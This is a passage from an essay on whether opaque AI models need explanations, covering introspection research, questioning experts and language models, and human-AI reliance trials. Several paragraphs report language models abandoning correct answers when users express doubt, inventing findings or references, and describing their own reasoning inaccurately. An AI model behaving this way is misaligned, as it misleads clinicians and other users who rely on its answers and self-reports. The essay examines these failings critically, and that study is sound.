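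Critics think these experiments prove less than they seem to. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenter expected. Other critics reanalysed one of Nisbett's experiments and found clear evidence that people did know what had influenced them. The shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and settled on the last pair because they could see no difference. In that case, position affected the choice only through the order in which they looked, and they were right that position was not a reason for it. The choice-blindness experiment shows that people can fail to notice a swap and then make up reasons, but it does not test whether they would have given the right reasons for their actual choice.

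More recent work suggests that people sometimes know their reasons well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main studies, people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relationship. Observers who saw all of a person's choices judged that person's weights less accurately, which suggests that people were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

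About half of the people choosing homes considered only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages fell only slightly when Morris and colleagues excluded them. A more serious limit is that the participants were not experts and the attributes were listed on the screen. A doctor weighing a written list of symptoms is in a similar position and may well know which ones mattered most to her, but a radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance has no such list.

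The evidence therefore supports the claim that experts can be wrong about their reasons, especially when they judge quickly and by eye, but not the stronger claim that their reports are useless as descriptions of how they decided.

### Feeling that one understands an expert

People also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments of about 400 online participants each. They asked people how well they understood the way a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes a particular decision, or the way an algorithm makes it. Some people gave a rating straight away, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Others first had to explain the process in detail. The average ratings were:

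| | Rated straight away | Explained it first |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading an MRI scan | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who did not have to explain anything rated their understanding of the radiologist about a point and a half higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among those who had tried to explain the process, the gap was only a third of a point. The gap also shrank for judges and recruiters, though people still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm.

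Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does the same. In a further experiment, some participants first had to describe how they differed from a radiologist. When they then had to explain the radiologist's process, their confidence that they understood it fell much less than other participants' did, because it had been less inflated to begin with. The same exercise did not significantly change the fall in confidence for an algorithm.

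These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a human decision is easier to understand. They don't show how much anyone understood, because the researchers measured only how people rated their own understanding. The participants were also laypeople thinking about radiologists in general, and none of them talked to one. A colleague who asks a particular radiologist about a particular scan may learn a great deal. The experiments also suggest that asking for details is useful, since trying to give them lowered people's confidence.

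Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that society may be worse off if it holds inscrutable but more accurate algorithms to stricter standards than the humans they would replace. Young (2022) sensibly replies, in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made*, that someone must first prove that the algorithms are more accurate.

### A doctor answers four questions

Questioning an expert can be useful even if her account of her own thinking is wrong. In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman arrives at a hospital short of breath, with a sharp pain on the left side of her chest when she breathes in. An X-ray shows a faint patch at the bottom of the left lung. The doctor diagnoses pneumonia and plans to send her home with antibiotics, but a colleague asks some questions first.

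The colleague first asks whether the doctor has considered the patient's gallbladder operation three weeks ago. She hasn't, because the operation is mentioned only on the second page of the referral letter. Surgery raises the risk of a blood clot travelling to the lungs, which can kill within hours and needs different treatment.

He then asks what points to pneumonia. She mentions the patch and a fever. The chart shows a temperature of 37.4°C, which is barely raised, and he knows a clot can also cause a patch on an X-ray. He has found that the evidence she cited is weak without examining her reasoning.

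Next he asks what she would expect to see if it were a clot. She says that one leg would probably be swollen and sore, and that this patient's legs looked the same. They check this with a tape measure and find that the left calf is four centimetres bigger and hurts when they press along the vein.

Finally, he asks whether she still thinks it is pneumonia. She says she is no longer sure and orders a scan of the lung arteries. The Wells score, a standard points score for lung clots, supports her decision. It gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg and 1.5 for recent surgery, and a total above 4 means doctors should normally go straight to the scan. When she first diagnosed pneumonia, she knew of nothing that would have scored a point.

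Suppose the doctor had really thought of pneumonia because she had already seen four cases of it that morning. Then her answer about the patch and the fever misdescribed her thinking, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. The colleague never found this out, but the patient still benefited because he found a missing fact, some weak evidence and a false claim, and because the doctor was willing to change her mind.

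Nisbett and Wilson's thesis also undermines his first question less than it seems to. They doubted that people can observe how a fact influenced their judgement, but accepted that people usually know what they paid attention to. So the doctor could honestly say that she had not known about the operation, even if she could not say how much weight she would have given it.

This kind of questioning gives the colleague a justification for the diagnosis or shows that there isn't one. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct is more useful than transparency for several purposes, including trust and the ability to contest the decision. On their view, a machine that could answer the colleague's questions well would not also need to reveal its calculations.

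Questioning can also make matters worse. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiment, people who had defended the wrong face tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. A similar trick with political opinions changed some people's views for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons. Some philosophers think this is useful because people who state a reason tend to act on it afterwards, which makes them more predictable. But if the colleague had only asked the doctor why she was so sure of pneumonia, defending the diagnosis might have made her surer. Asking about facts she had left out and findings that would prove her wrong was more useful.

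### What a language model's answers are worth

Unlike a network that only labels X-rays, a language model can answer a colleague's questions about a diagnosis. It can read the referral letter, list the evidence for pneumonia, describe what a clot would look like and revise its diagnosis. The value of each answer depends on whether the colleague can check it without relying on the model's description of its own reasoning.

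If he asks whether the model took account of the operation, it may answer yes, but that answer, like its written-out reasoning, may not be true. He can test it by deleting the operation from the notes and running the model again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the operation probably made little difference to it. He can't make a doctor forget a fact and start again, so a machine is easier to question in this respect, though he still has to think of the right fact to remove.

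Once someone has checked the evidence a model cites, such as a temperature on a patient's chart, it is as good as the same evidence cited by a doctor. But language models sometimes invent findings or references, so a doctor has to check each one, and a model's list of ten reasons takes longer to check than another doctor's two.

A model can also make a claim such as "a clot would make the leg swell", and measuring the leg can refute it just as well. It is less certain whether the model will stick to that claim in the next case. A doctor and her colleagues remember yesterday's mistake, but a model may start each conversation with no memory of the last one and answer differently if the question is reworded. On the other hand, a hospital can run the model on 200 old cases in an afternoon and count how often it follows its own stated rule, while learning as much about a doctor would take years.

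A language model's responses to questioning need the most care when it changes its answer, because it may do so as readily under pressure as in response to evidence. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that several leading AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt. Newer models may do this less, but a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

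This matters because questioning a model makes it less accurate if it changes its answers too easily. Suppose it diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor then asks of every diagnosis, "Are you sure?" If the model corrects eight of its ten mistakes but also abandons 18 of its 90 correct answers, it ends up right about only 80 patients. The question would improve its accuracy only if it abandoned fewer than eight correct answers. A junior doctor facing a sceptical consultant may have the same problem. A useful test is to compare how often the model changes its answer when someone merely expresses doubt with how often it does so when given a relevant new fact, such as the operation.

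Questioning a language model can therefore already provide some of the benefits of questioning an expert, and a model can be put through some tests that no expert could undergo. This strengthens the double standard argument, but only for models that can hold a conversation and only where somebody checks their answers.

### When a machine needs a different explanation

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that machines should meet a higher standard in two kinds of situation. The first is a design fault. In 2018, a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied on a single sensor, and when the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation is correct, but an engineer who wants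 to prevent another crash also has to know about the sensor.

We sometimes want to explain people's behavior by how their brains work rather than by what they intend. If a man with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities, his friends attribute it to the disorder, not to a wish to insult anyone. But neuroscientists can seldom explain a decision by the wiring of a brain, and they can't easily rewire it. Engineers can examine and change software, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think engineers bear more responsibility for how it behaves. Zerilli and colleagues had accepted that stricter standards would probably be justified where machines could do far better than people, but said nobody had claimed this about transparency. Günther and Kasirzadeh do claim it, at least for transparency about a system's design.

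The Boeing example is less helpful for opaque models, because the company's engineers had written the rules that its software followed. Nobody can point to the equivalent of Boeing's single sensor among the millions of numbers in a neural network. But much of the system around a network can be inspected, including which machines supply its data, what happens when one of them fails, and which patients were missing from its training data. A hospital can ask for all of this today, and it is a more complete record than any doctor's education leaves.

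The second kind of situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box, a model whose "reasons" nobody can identify even when it works well. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures made of 1,200 pixel values. One of the features it calculates might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅,

where each x is the value of one pixel. No belief about dogs corresponds to this. It might be true that the network would have answered "dog" if the second pixel had been blue, but that may not hold for the next picture, so it does not help anyone predict what the network will do. The insurer's explanation was useful because drivers know what night driving is and can do less of it.

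This is a strong objection to the claim that any opaque model can give reasons like a person's, but it doesn't quite establish the need for a double standard. When a radiologist says that a lump has an irregular edge, her colleagues can look for one in the next scan, whatever went on in her brain. If the network can't give a reason that is useful in the same way, it fails the standard we apply to her. Günther and Kasirzadeh think that we then have to rely on explanations of the network's design, but a doctor couldn't learn from these why it gave a particular answer about a patient.

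### Whether human errors are more predictable

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines can be as transparent as people, but objects that a machine's hidden processes may be more dangerous. He mentions the fear that a powerful AI might turn the universe into paper clips because someone told it to make them, which no human decision-maker would do. He also has the more ordinary worry that machines will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Human thinking evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so he considers its hidden processes relatively "stable, uniform, and safe", whereas AI systems change quickly and differ greatly in their data and goals. He denies that this is a double standard because he would demand the same extra transparency from any humans who were as unpredictable.

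The record of expert error does not fit this description very well. In 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues compared 115 American pathologists' readings of breast biopsies with the consensus diagnosis of three specialists. The pathologists agreed with the specialists on 96% of the invasive cancers but only 48% of the cases of atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. When some of the pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later, they repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only about half the time. An unaltered image model will normally give the same answer for the same slide every time, so in this narrow sense it is more consistent than a pathologist, and its copies agree with one another more than pathologists do.

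Even when experts agree, they may share a mistake, as the surgeons who performed radical mastectomies did. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths, and 20 of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla many times larger than a typical growth. An expert's hidden motives can also be dangerous. The English doctor Harold Shipman killed about 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, according to the official inquiry, while other doctors countersigned cremation forms for many of them. Part of the evidence against him came from his surgery's computer, which had recorded the true dates of entries he had backdated.

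Hill could reply that these errors are at least familiar. Pathologists disagree mostly about borderline cases. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia because of the metal marker that shows which hospital took the X-ray, but the networks trained on images from Mount Sinai could learn to do almost that. This is a better argument than the ones about stability or uniformity, and it also explains why questioning works as well as it does. The colleague in the example asked about the operation because doctors know that other doctors overlook things in a patient's history and stick to their first diagnosis. Nobody would have thought to check whether a network relied on the marker until somebody discovered the problem.

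But people can become familiar with a machine's errors too. Hill himself says there might be no relevant difference if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. A hospital that kept one image model unchanged for years, and recorded its errors, could partly meet that condition. This would be much harder with a language model that the developer replaces every few months, because each new version might make different errors from the ones the hospital's doctors had learned to ask about.

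## What happens when an expert decides with the model's advice

The usual compromise is to let an opaque model advise an accountable expert, who makes the decision. People hope she will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but a small calculation shows that this is harder than it sounds.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a growth is malignant. The model is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%, and their errors are independent, so neither does worse than usual on the cases the other gets wrong. In 100 typical cases:

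| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 18 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 2 |

They disagree in 26 cases, and the expert is right in only eight of those, or 31%. The accuracy of the final decisions depends on what she does in the 26:

| When they disagree, the expert | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| always follows the model | 90% |
| always keeps her own answer | 80% |
| keeps her own answer in a random 72% of cases | 82.8% |
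| always knows which of them is right | 98% |

An expert who overrules the model at random makes the decisions worse, and the more often she does it, the worse they get. To do better than the model would alone, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. If she keeps her answer in all eight cases where she is right, she can also keep it in up to seven of the 18 where she is wrong and still beat the model. If she recognises only four of the eight, she can make at most three such mistakes.

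Even the 98% depends on the expert's errors being independent of the model's. If she is also wrong in all ten cases that the model gets wrong, overruling it can add errors but never correct one. A model that learned from radiologists' labels may share many of their mistakes, and a radiologist would then catch fewer of its errors.

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separately measures two ways people fall short of it. They can follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or they can be bad at telling when it is right. The expert in the example could fix the first problem by always following the model, which would make her 90% accurate. To do better than that, she would have to get better at telling when the model is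 right.

Ferrario and colleagues point out that researchers can measure a team's success only afterwards, once they have the right answers. A good record may justify confidence in the team, but a doctor can't tell from it whether to accept the model's advice about the patient in front of her.

### Experiments with advice

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive (described in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*). Participants answered alone, then saw the answer of a model that was 86% accurate. They could then change their own answer, and they earned extra money for each correct one. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They judged 55.5% of the reviews correctly without the model's help and 53.9% with it.

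Buijsman attributes this to people ignoring the model, but that can't be the whole explanation. Someone who ignored it completely would have stayed at 55.5% accuracy, and someone who switched to the model's answer in a random 28% of disagreements would have risen to about 64%. For accuracy to fall, participants must have swapped right answers for wrong ones more often than the reverse. Perhaps the model was less than 86% accurate on these reviews. The experiment is good evidence that people often reject advice when their own answers are little better than guesses, but it is less clear how much accuracy they lost by doing so.

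People can also follow a model too readily. In another experiment, researchers gave business problems to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They designed one problem to combine a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. In a book extract published by Big Think, Ethan Mollick reports that consultants solved it 84% of the time without AI but only 60 to 70% of the time with it. Buijsman adds that consultants given a short training session on using the AI did even worse, probably because they copied its answers more readily.

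Telling people how accurate a model is has only a small effect on how often they agree with it. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman cites, people who were told a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 75% for those told it was 60% accurate.

The best-known experiment with professionals is Dell’Acqua’s *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate’s maths test score. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had advice from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters practised on 12 applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted.

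Dell'Acqua expected a more accurate but still imperfect AI to make recruiters lazy. Suppose that checking an application carefully always reveals the right answer, but the effort bothers a recruiter as much as a 10% risk of being wrong. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, she checks every application and makes no mistakes. With one that is right 92% of the time, checking isn't worth the effort, so she accepts its answers and gets 8% wrong.

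The results partly supported this. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and made slightly worse decisions, but the difference in decisions was statistically significant only on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than novices when the AI was always right, because they kept overruling it. Dell'Acqua found that both imperfect AIs helped on average, contrary to Mollick's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI.

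Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out approximate accuracies from the paper's regression results:

| Recruiters' help | AI alone | Recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures, recruiters with the better AI did about as well as if they had ignored it in a random five out of six disagreements. They may have put in less effort, but following the AI too much did not hold down their scores. Collins also doubts that the gap between the two groups would replicate. The recruiters' instructions gave different percentages for the two AIs, and also described one as performing "very well" and the other only as performing "well".

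### When the combination beats both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and spotting fake reviews, it expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference in performance divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

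The average conceals a large difference between two kinds of case. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One research group used the same design for several tasks and got both results:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
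| Pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the errors were independent, someone who always knew whether to believe herself or the AI would have identified about 95% of the birds, so the participants came fairly close to the best possible result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, an expert may not catch the errors of a model that outperforms her, because she may lack the knowledge to recognise them.

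*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later analysis by the same team, covers generative AI, which includes language models. The team pooled results from 420 papers and found almost the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the team checked only small samples by hand, so individual figures may contain errors. But the main result is more believable because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different experiments.

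### Trials with clinicians

Many of these experiments used online volunteers, who may use a model's advice less well than doctors would. In a 2025 randomised trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients described in written cases. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

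Another 2025 trial, by Selin Everett and colleagues, tested a more careful way of combining doctors and AI. The doctor and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the two combined groups was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse, and it gives no sign that they improved them.

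Doctors did worse when some of the advice was wrong. In a third trial from 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73%, while the others scored about 85%. All 44 had taken a course on using AI that included checking its output.

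Trials with real patients rarely show whether the clinician adds anything to the model. MASAI, for example, had no group in which the model worked alone. Such trials can show that AI helps doctors, but a hospital choosing whether a model should advise doctors or make decisions alone also needs to know whether the doctors' involvement improves the results.

### Whether explanations improve reliance

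Explanations of a model's answers might help experts tell when it is wrong. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American clinicians. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients they got advice from an ordinary model, and for others from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a saliency map of the chest X-ray.

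Without any advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The advice changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model, even though some of the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The small difference the explanations made could easily be due to chance.

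An improvement with an ordinary model can also be misleading. In the example at the start of this section, the expert kept her own answer in 72% of disagreements. Suppose explanations make the model more persuasive, so that she keeps her own answer in only 36%, but don't help her tell when the model is wrong. Her accuracy rises from 82.8% to 86.4%, and researchers running a trial would conclude that explanations help. If a fault then cuts the model's accuracy to 60%, her accuracy falls to 67.2%, compared with 74.4% without the explanations. Researchers therefore need to test explanations on cases where the model is wrong as well as on typical ones.

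Explanations often persuade people without helping them judge whether the advice is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations cited sources or when the wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies. In another experiment, 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures. The researchers tried a standing warning, highlighting of the model's low-confidence words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each made people follow wrong advice less often in at least some settings, but none generally improved appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after a bad decision.

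*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyses an earlier hotel-review experiment and finds that a simple statement of the model's accuracy did more to help people judge when to follow the model than colouring the words that influenced its prediction.

The pooled evidence on explanations is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Explanations would also produce such gains if they only made a good model more persuasive.

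Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easy to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI's help and relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation made checking much less work than solving the maze. If the AI draws its route, anyone can see whether it goes through a wall without knowing how the AI found it. A doctor can sometimes check a diagnosis in the same way, as when a colleague suggests measuring a patient's leg. But a coloured patch on an X-ray gives her little to check, because she still has to decide whether the patch is a tumour.

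Part of the difficulty is that developers rarely find out whether their explanations are useful. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), most studies score explanations on mathematical properties, such as how few features they mention, that give little indication of whether the explanations improve anyone's decisions.

### Why people who care only about outcomes might want explainability

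Buijsman builds these findings into an argument against London and others who think accuracy matters more than explanation. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter:

1. What affects patients, applicants and defendants is the final decision.
2. In high-stakes settings, a person usually stands between the model and that decision, often because the law requires it.
3. People who can't see why a model gave an answer find it hard to judge when to follow it, so they follow it too much or too little.
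4. A more accurate opaque model can therefore lead to worse final decisions than a less accurate one that people understand.

In the example, a small increase in how often the expert follows the model would make up for the model being less accurate. If she follows the opaque model in 28% of disagreements, she is right 82.8% of the time. With an interpretable model that is right only 88% of the time, she would do better than that by following it in more than 35% of disagreements, even if she chose which ones at random.

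Buijsman's first two premises are hard to dispute, and the experiments support the claim that people often rely on models badly. He has less evidence that explanations would fix this. He admits that the usual methods of explanation, such as listing the most influential features, make little or no difference to how well people decide. He replies that these methods don't make people better at predicting the model's answers either, so they have failed to explain the model, and we can't learn from studies of them what real understanding would do. He may be right, but then most of the available evidence neither supports nor undermines his view.

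In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, even after it began making more mistakes. After that, the people who had relied on it most while it was accurate did worst. This suggests that explanations may be most valuable as protection against a model that gets worse, and a trial in which the model performs steadily would not detect that benefit.

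*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) makes a related argument about medicine. Patients benefit from a model only if doctors use it, and doctors are especially likely to reject its advice when they are experts themselves, have seen it make a mistake, or find it opaque. Even if doctors' preference for models they understand is a prejudice, a developer who knows about it may do more good with a slightly less accurate model that doctors will use.

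They also think the preference can be reasonable. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas, which the pathologists would then interpret themselves. For that purpose, they may care more about why the AI marked an area than about the AI's overall accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that always preferring the more accurate black box could itself be a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for always preferring the simpler model.

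The two sides disagree less than their criticism of each other suggests. London made an exception for a proven benefit to patients, and Hatherley and colleagues say that the way doctors respond to a model could produce one. A trial that gave some doctors the opaque model and others the interpretable one, then compared their patients' outcomes, would satisfy both sides. Until there is such a trial, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will make better use of the interpretable model. Bell and colleagues found that people understood interpretable models no better than opaque ones.

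### The case for removing the expert

The same evidence can instead support taking the decision away from experts. If they mostly make a better model's decisions worse by overruling it, the simplest remedy is to stop them. In the example, this would immediately raise accuracy from 82.8% to 90%, without any progress in explaining models. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like the one in the recruiter study, because the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time if the recruiters had left its answers alone.

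This is a serious problem for Buijsman's argument. It shows that explanations may be worth having if a person makes the final decision, but someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to assume that a person should. Buijsman concedes that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that still gives better results after counting all the difficulties of using it. He doubts that such systems will often do so when people have to accept or reject the model's answer, but letting the model decide alone would remove that difficulty.

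The reply is strongest for narrow tasks in which the person and the model have the same information. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to judge only mathematical ability, but a real employer also cares whether a candidate can work with other people. A doctor can see that a patient is confused, or hear from the patient's wife that he has stopped taking his tablets, when neither fact is in the model's data. In the bird experiment, people were better than the AI, and removing them would have cut accuracy from 90% to 73%.

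A hospital could also limit when doctors may overrule the model. If the model works from a list of recorded facts, the hospital could allow an override only when the doctor can name a relevant fact the model did not have, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. If she knows such a fact in three of every 100 cases, and the model is wrong in all three, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. The rule also prevents most harmful overrides, which happen when doctors look at the same evidence as the model and prefer their own reading.

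Keeping an expert in the decision also takes time. If a doctor spends five minutes checking each answer and raises accuracy by one percentage point, she works for more than eight hours to prevent one error. Ferrario and colleagues think researchers should report such drawbacks along with any gain. Eight hours may be well spent if the error would have killed someone, but she could perhaps have done more good by seeing other patients.

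### Losing the skill to notice failures

Removing the expert also removes a way to notice that the model is failing, a loss that a comparison of error rates doesn't measure. An expert who reads cases independently will disagree with the model more often when it fails, which the hospital can see even if nobody yet knows the right answers. In the example, the expert and the model normally disagree in 26% of cases. If a fault cuts the model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, they will disagree in 44%. The hospital would probably notice the increase within a hundred cases, long before the missed cancers came to light.

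This warning depends on her skill. If she has had so little practice that she is right only 60% of the time, she will disagree with a working model in 42% of cases and with the faulty one in 48%. Over a hundred cases, a rise that small could easily be due to chance. She would also be a poor replacement if the hospital had to switch the model off.

Some evidence suggests that experts lose skill in this way. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.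 The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled can't settle the question, because they did not measure how well people keep their skills.

The Polish doctors still performed every examination and made every decision, so if the AI did weaken their skills, it did so under the compromise that is supposed to keep an expert in control. Any such loss of skill therefore counts against letting a model advise as well as against letting it decide. An expert who always sees the model's answer first also stops being an independent check, since she may agree with it only because she has seen it.

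Independent reading avoids much of this. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting people's and AI's judgements separately and then combining them. Buijsman describes a Swedish breast-screening study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues in which one radiologist and one AI each read the mammograms, and a woman went on to further assessment if either flagged hers. The radiologist keeps practising, and the AI can't sway her first reading. Like any two readers whose mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss fewer cancers than either would alone. But their false alarms add up, so if each wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, together they will flag almost 10%.

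A hospital that lets the model decide could still ask its radiologists to read a random tenth of the scans before seeing the model's answers. If their readings replaced the model's, overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 89%. If the readings served only as a check, accuracy would stay at 90%, and the radiologists would get regular practice and a list of disagreements to investigate. The hospital would have to pay them to read scans that the model has already read, which will be hard to justify if it bought the model to save their time.

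## Whether people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Radiologists who keep reading a sample of scans help a hospital catch a model's errors, but these checks don't explain why the model flagged a particular patient. Some philosophers think certain decisions wrong people if nobody can give them reasons, even when the decisions are accurate. Wronging someone means giving her a legitimate complaint, and it doesn't require making her worse off. A man who secretly reads his friend's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out and it never affects her. If an accurate decision can wrong people in this way, reducing the model's error rate won't resolve their complaint.

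### A hundred prisoners

Philosophers of legal proof have a well-known example in which accuracy does not seem to be enough. In a prison yard, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner stood aside. A prosecutor charges one of the hundred but can prove only that he was in the yard. He is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think the court should acquit him.

The same people would convict on the testimony of an eyewitness whose identifications are right 95% of the time. Convicting all hundred prisoners for being in the yard would punish one innocent man, while convicting a hundred people on the testimony of such witnesses would punish about five innocent people. Anyone who accepts the testimony but rejects the statistic must care about something besides the number of errors.

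In 1986, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the difference lies in what causes the evidence. A witness points to a man because she saw him hit the guard, so his guilt helps cause her testimony. But what he did in the yard didn't cause him to be there. Thomson thought that if a court convicted him because of the 99% figure and he was guilty, it would be right only by luck.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a different explanation in 2012. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accused been innocent. The witness's testimony is sensitive, but the yard figure isn't. They doubt that courts should give up accuracy just to have sensitive evidence, so they offer a practical reason to want it, based on incentives. If being in the yard is enough for a conviction, a prisoner there has nothing to gain by staying out of the attack, because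 the court will punish him either way.

Being in the yard is a fact about an individual, just as his age and record are. A defender of opaque models therefore can't distinguish the model from the prosecutor's case by saying that the model uses facts about the individual while the prosecutor has only a figure about a group. Both explanations depend on how the fact relates to what the court is trying to establish.

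Some opaque models do well by this standard. A tumour changes a scan, so a model that responds to the tumour would have given a different answer if the patient had been healthy. A model that responds to a hospital's metal marker might have flagged her even if she had been healthy, so its answer is more like the yard figure. Researchers can tell which kind of model they have by testing it on ill and healthy patients from the same hospital, without following its calculation.

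Risk scores are harder to defend, because a crime that hasn't happened can't have left evidence. The point about incentives is more useful here. A score that counts a man's own offences gives him a reason to stay out of trouble, which even a very accurate score based on his neighbours' arrests does not.

The example is less persuasive in medicine. If 99 of 100 wedding guests caught a dangerous infection, a doctor could reasonably treat a guest she couldn't test, and nobody would think she had wronged him. People's reluctance seems to be about blame and punishment, so it probably applies to a model that accuses people of benefit fraud but not to one that reads X-rays.

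The yard figure is also completely transparent. The court could explain it to the prisoner in one sentence, and could convict him using an interpretable model that relied on it. The example is therefore good evidence that accuracy isn't always enough, but it doesn't show that an explanation would supply what's missing.

### Acting for oneself within an institution

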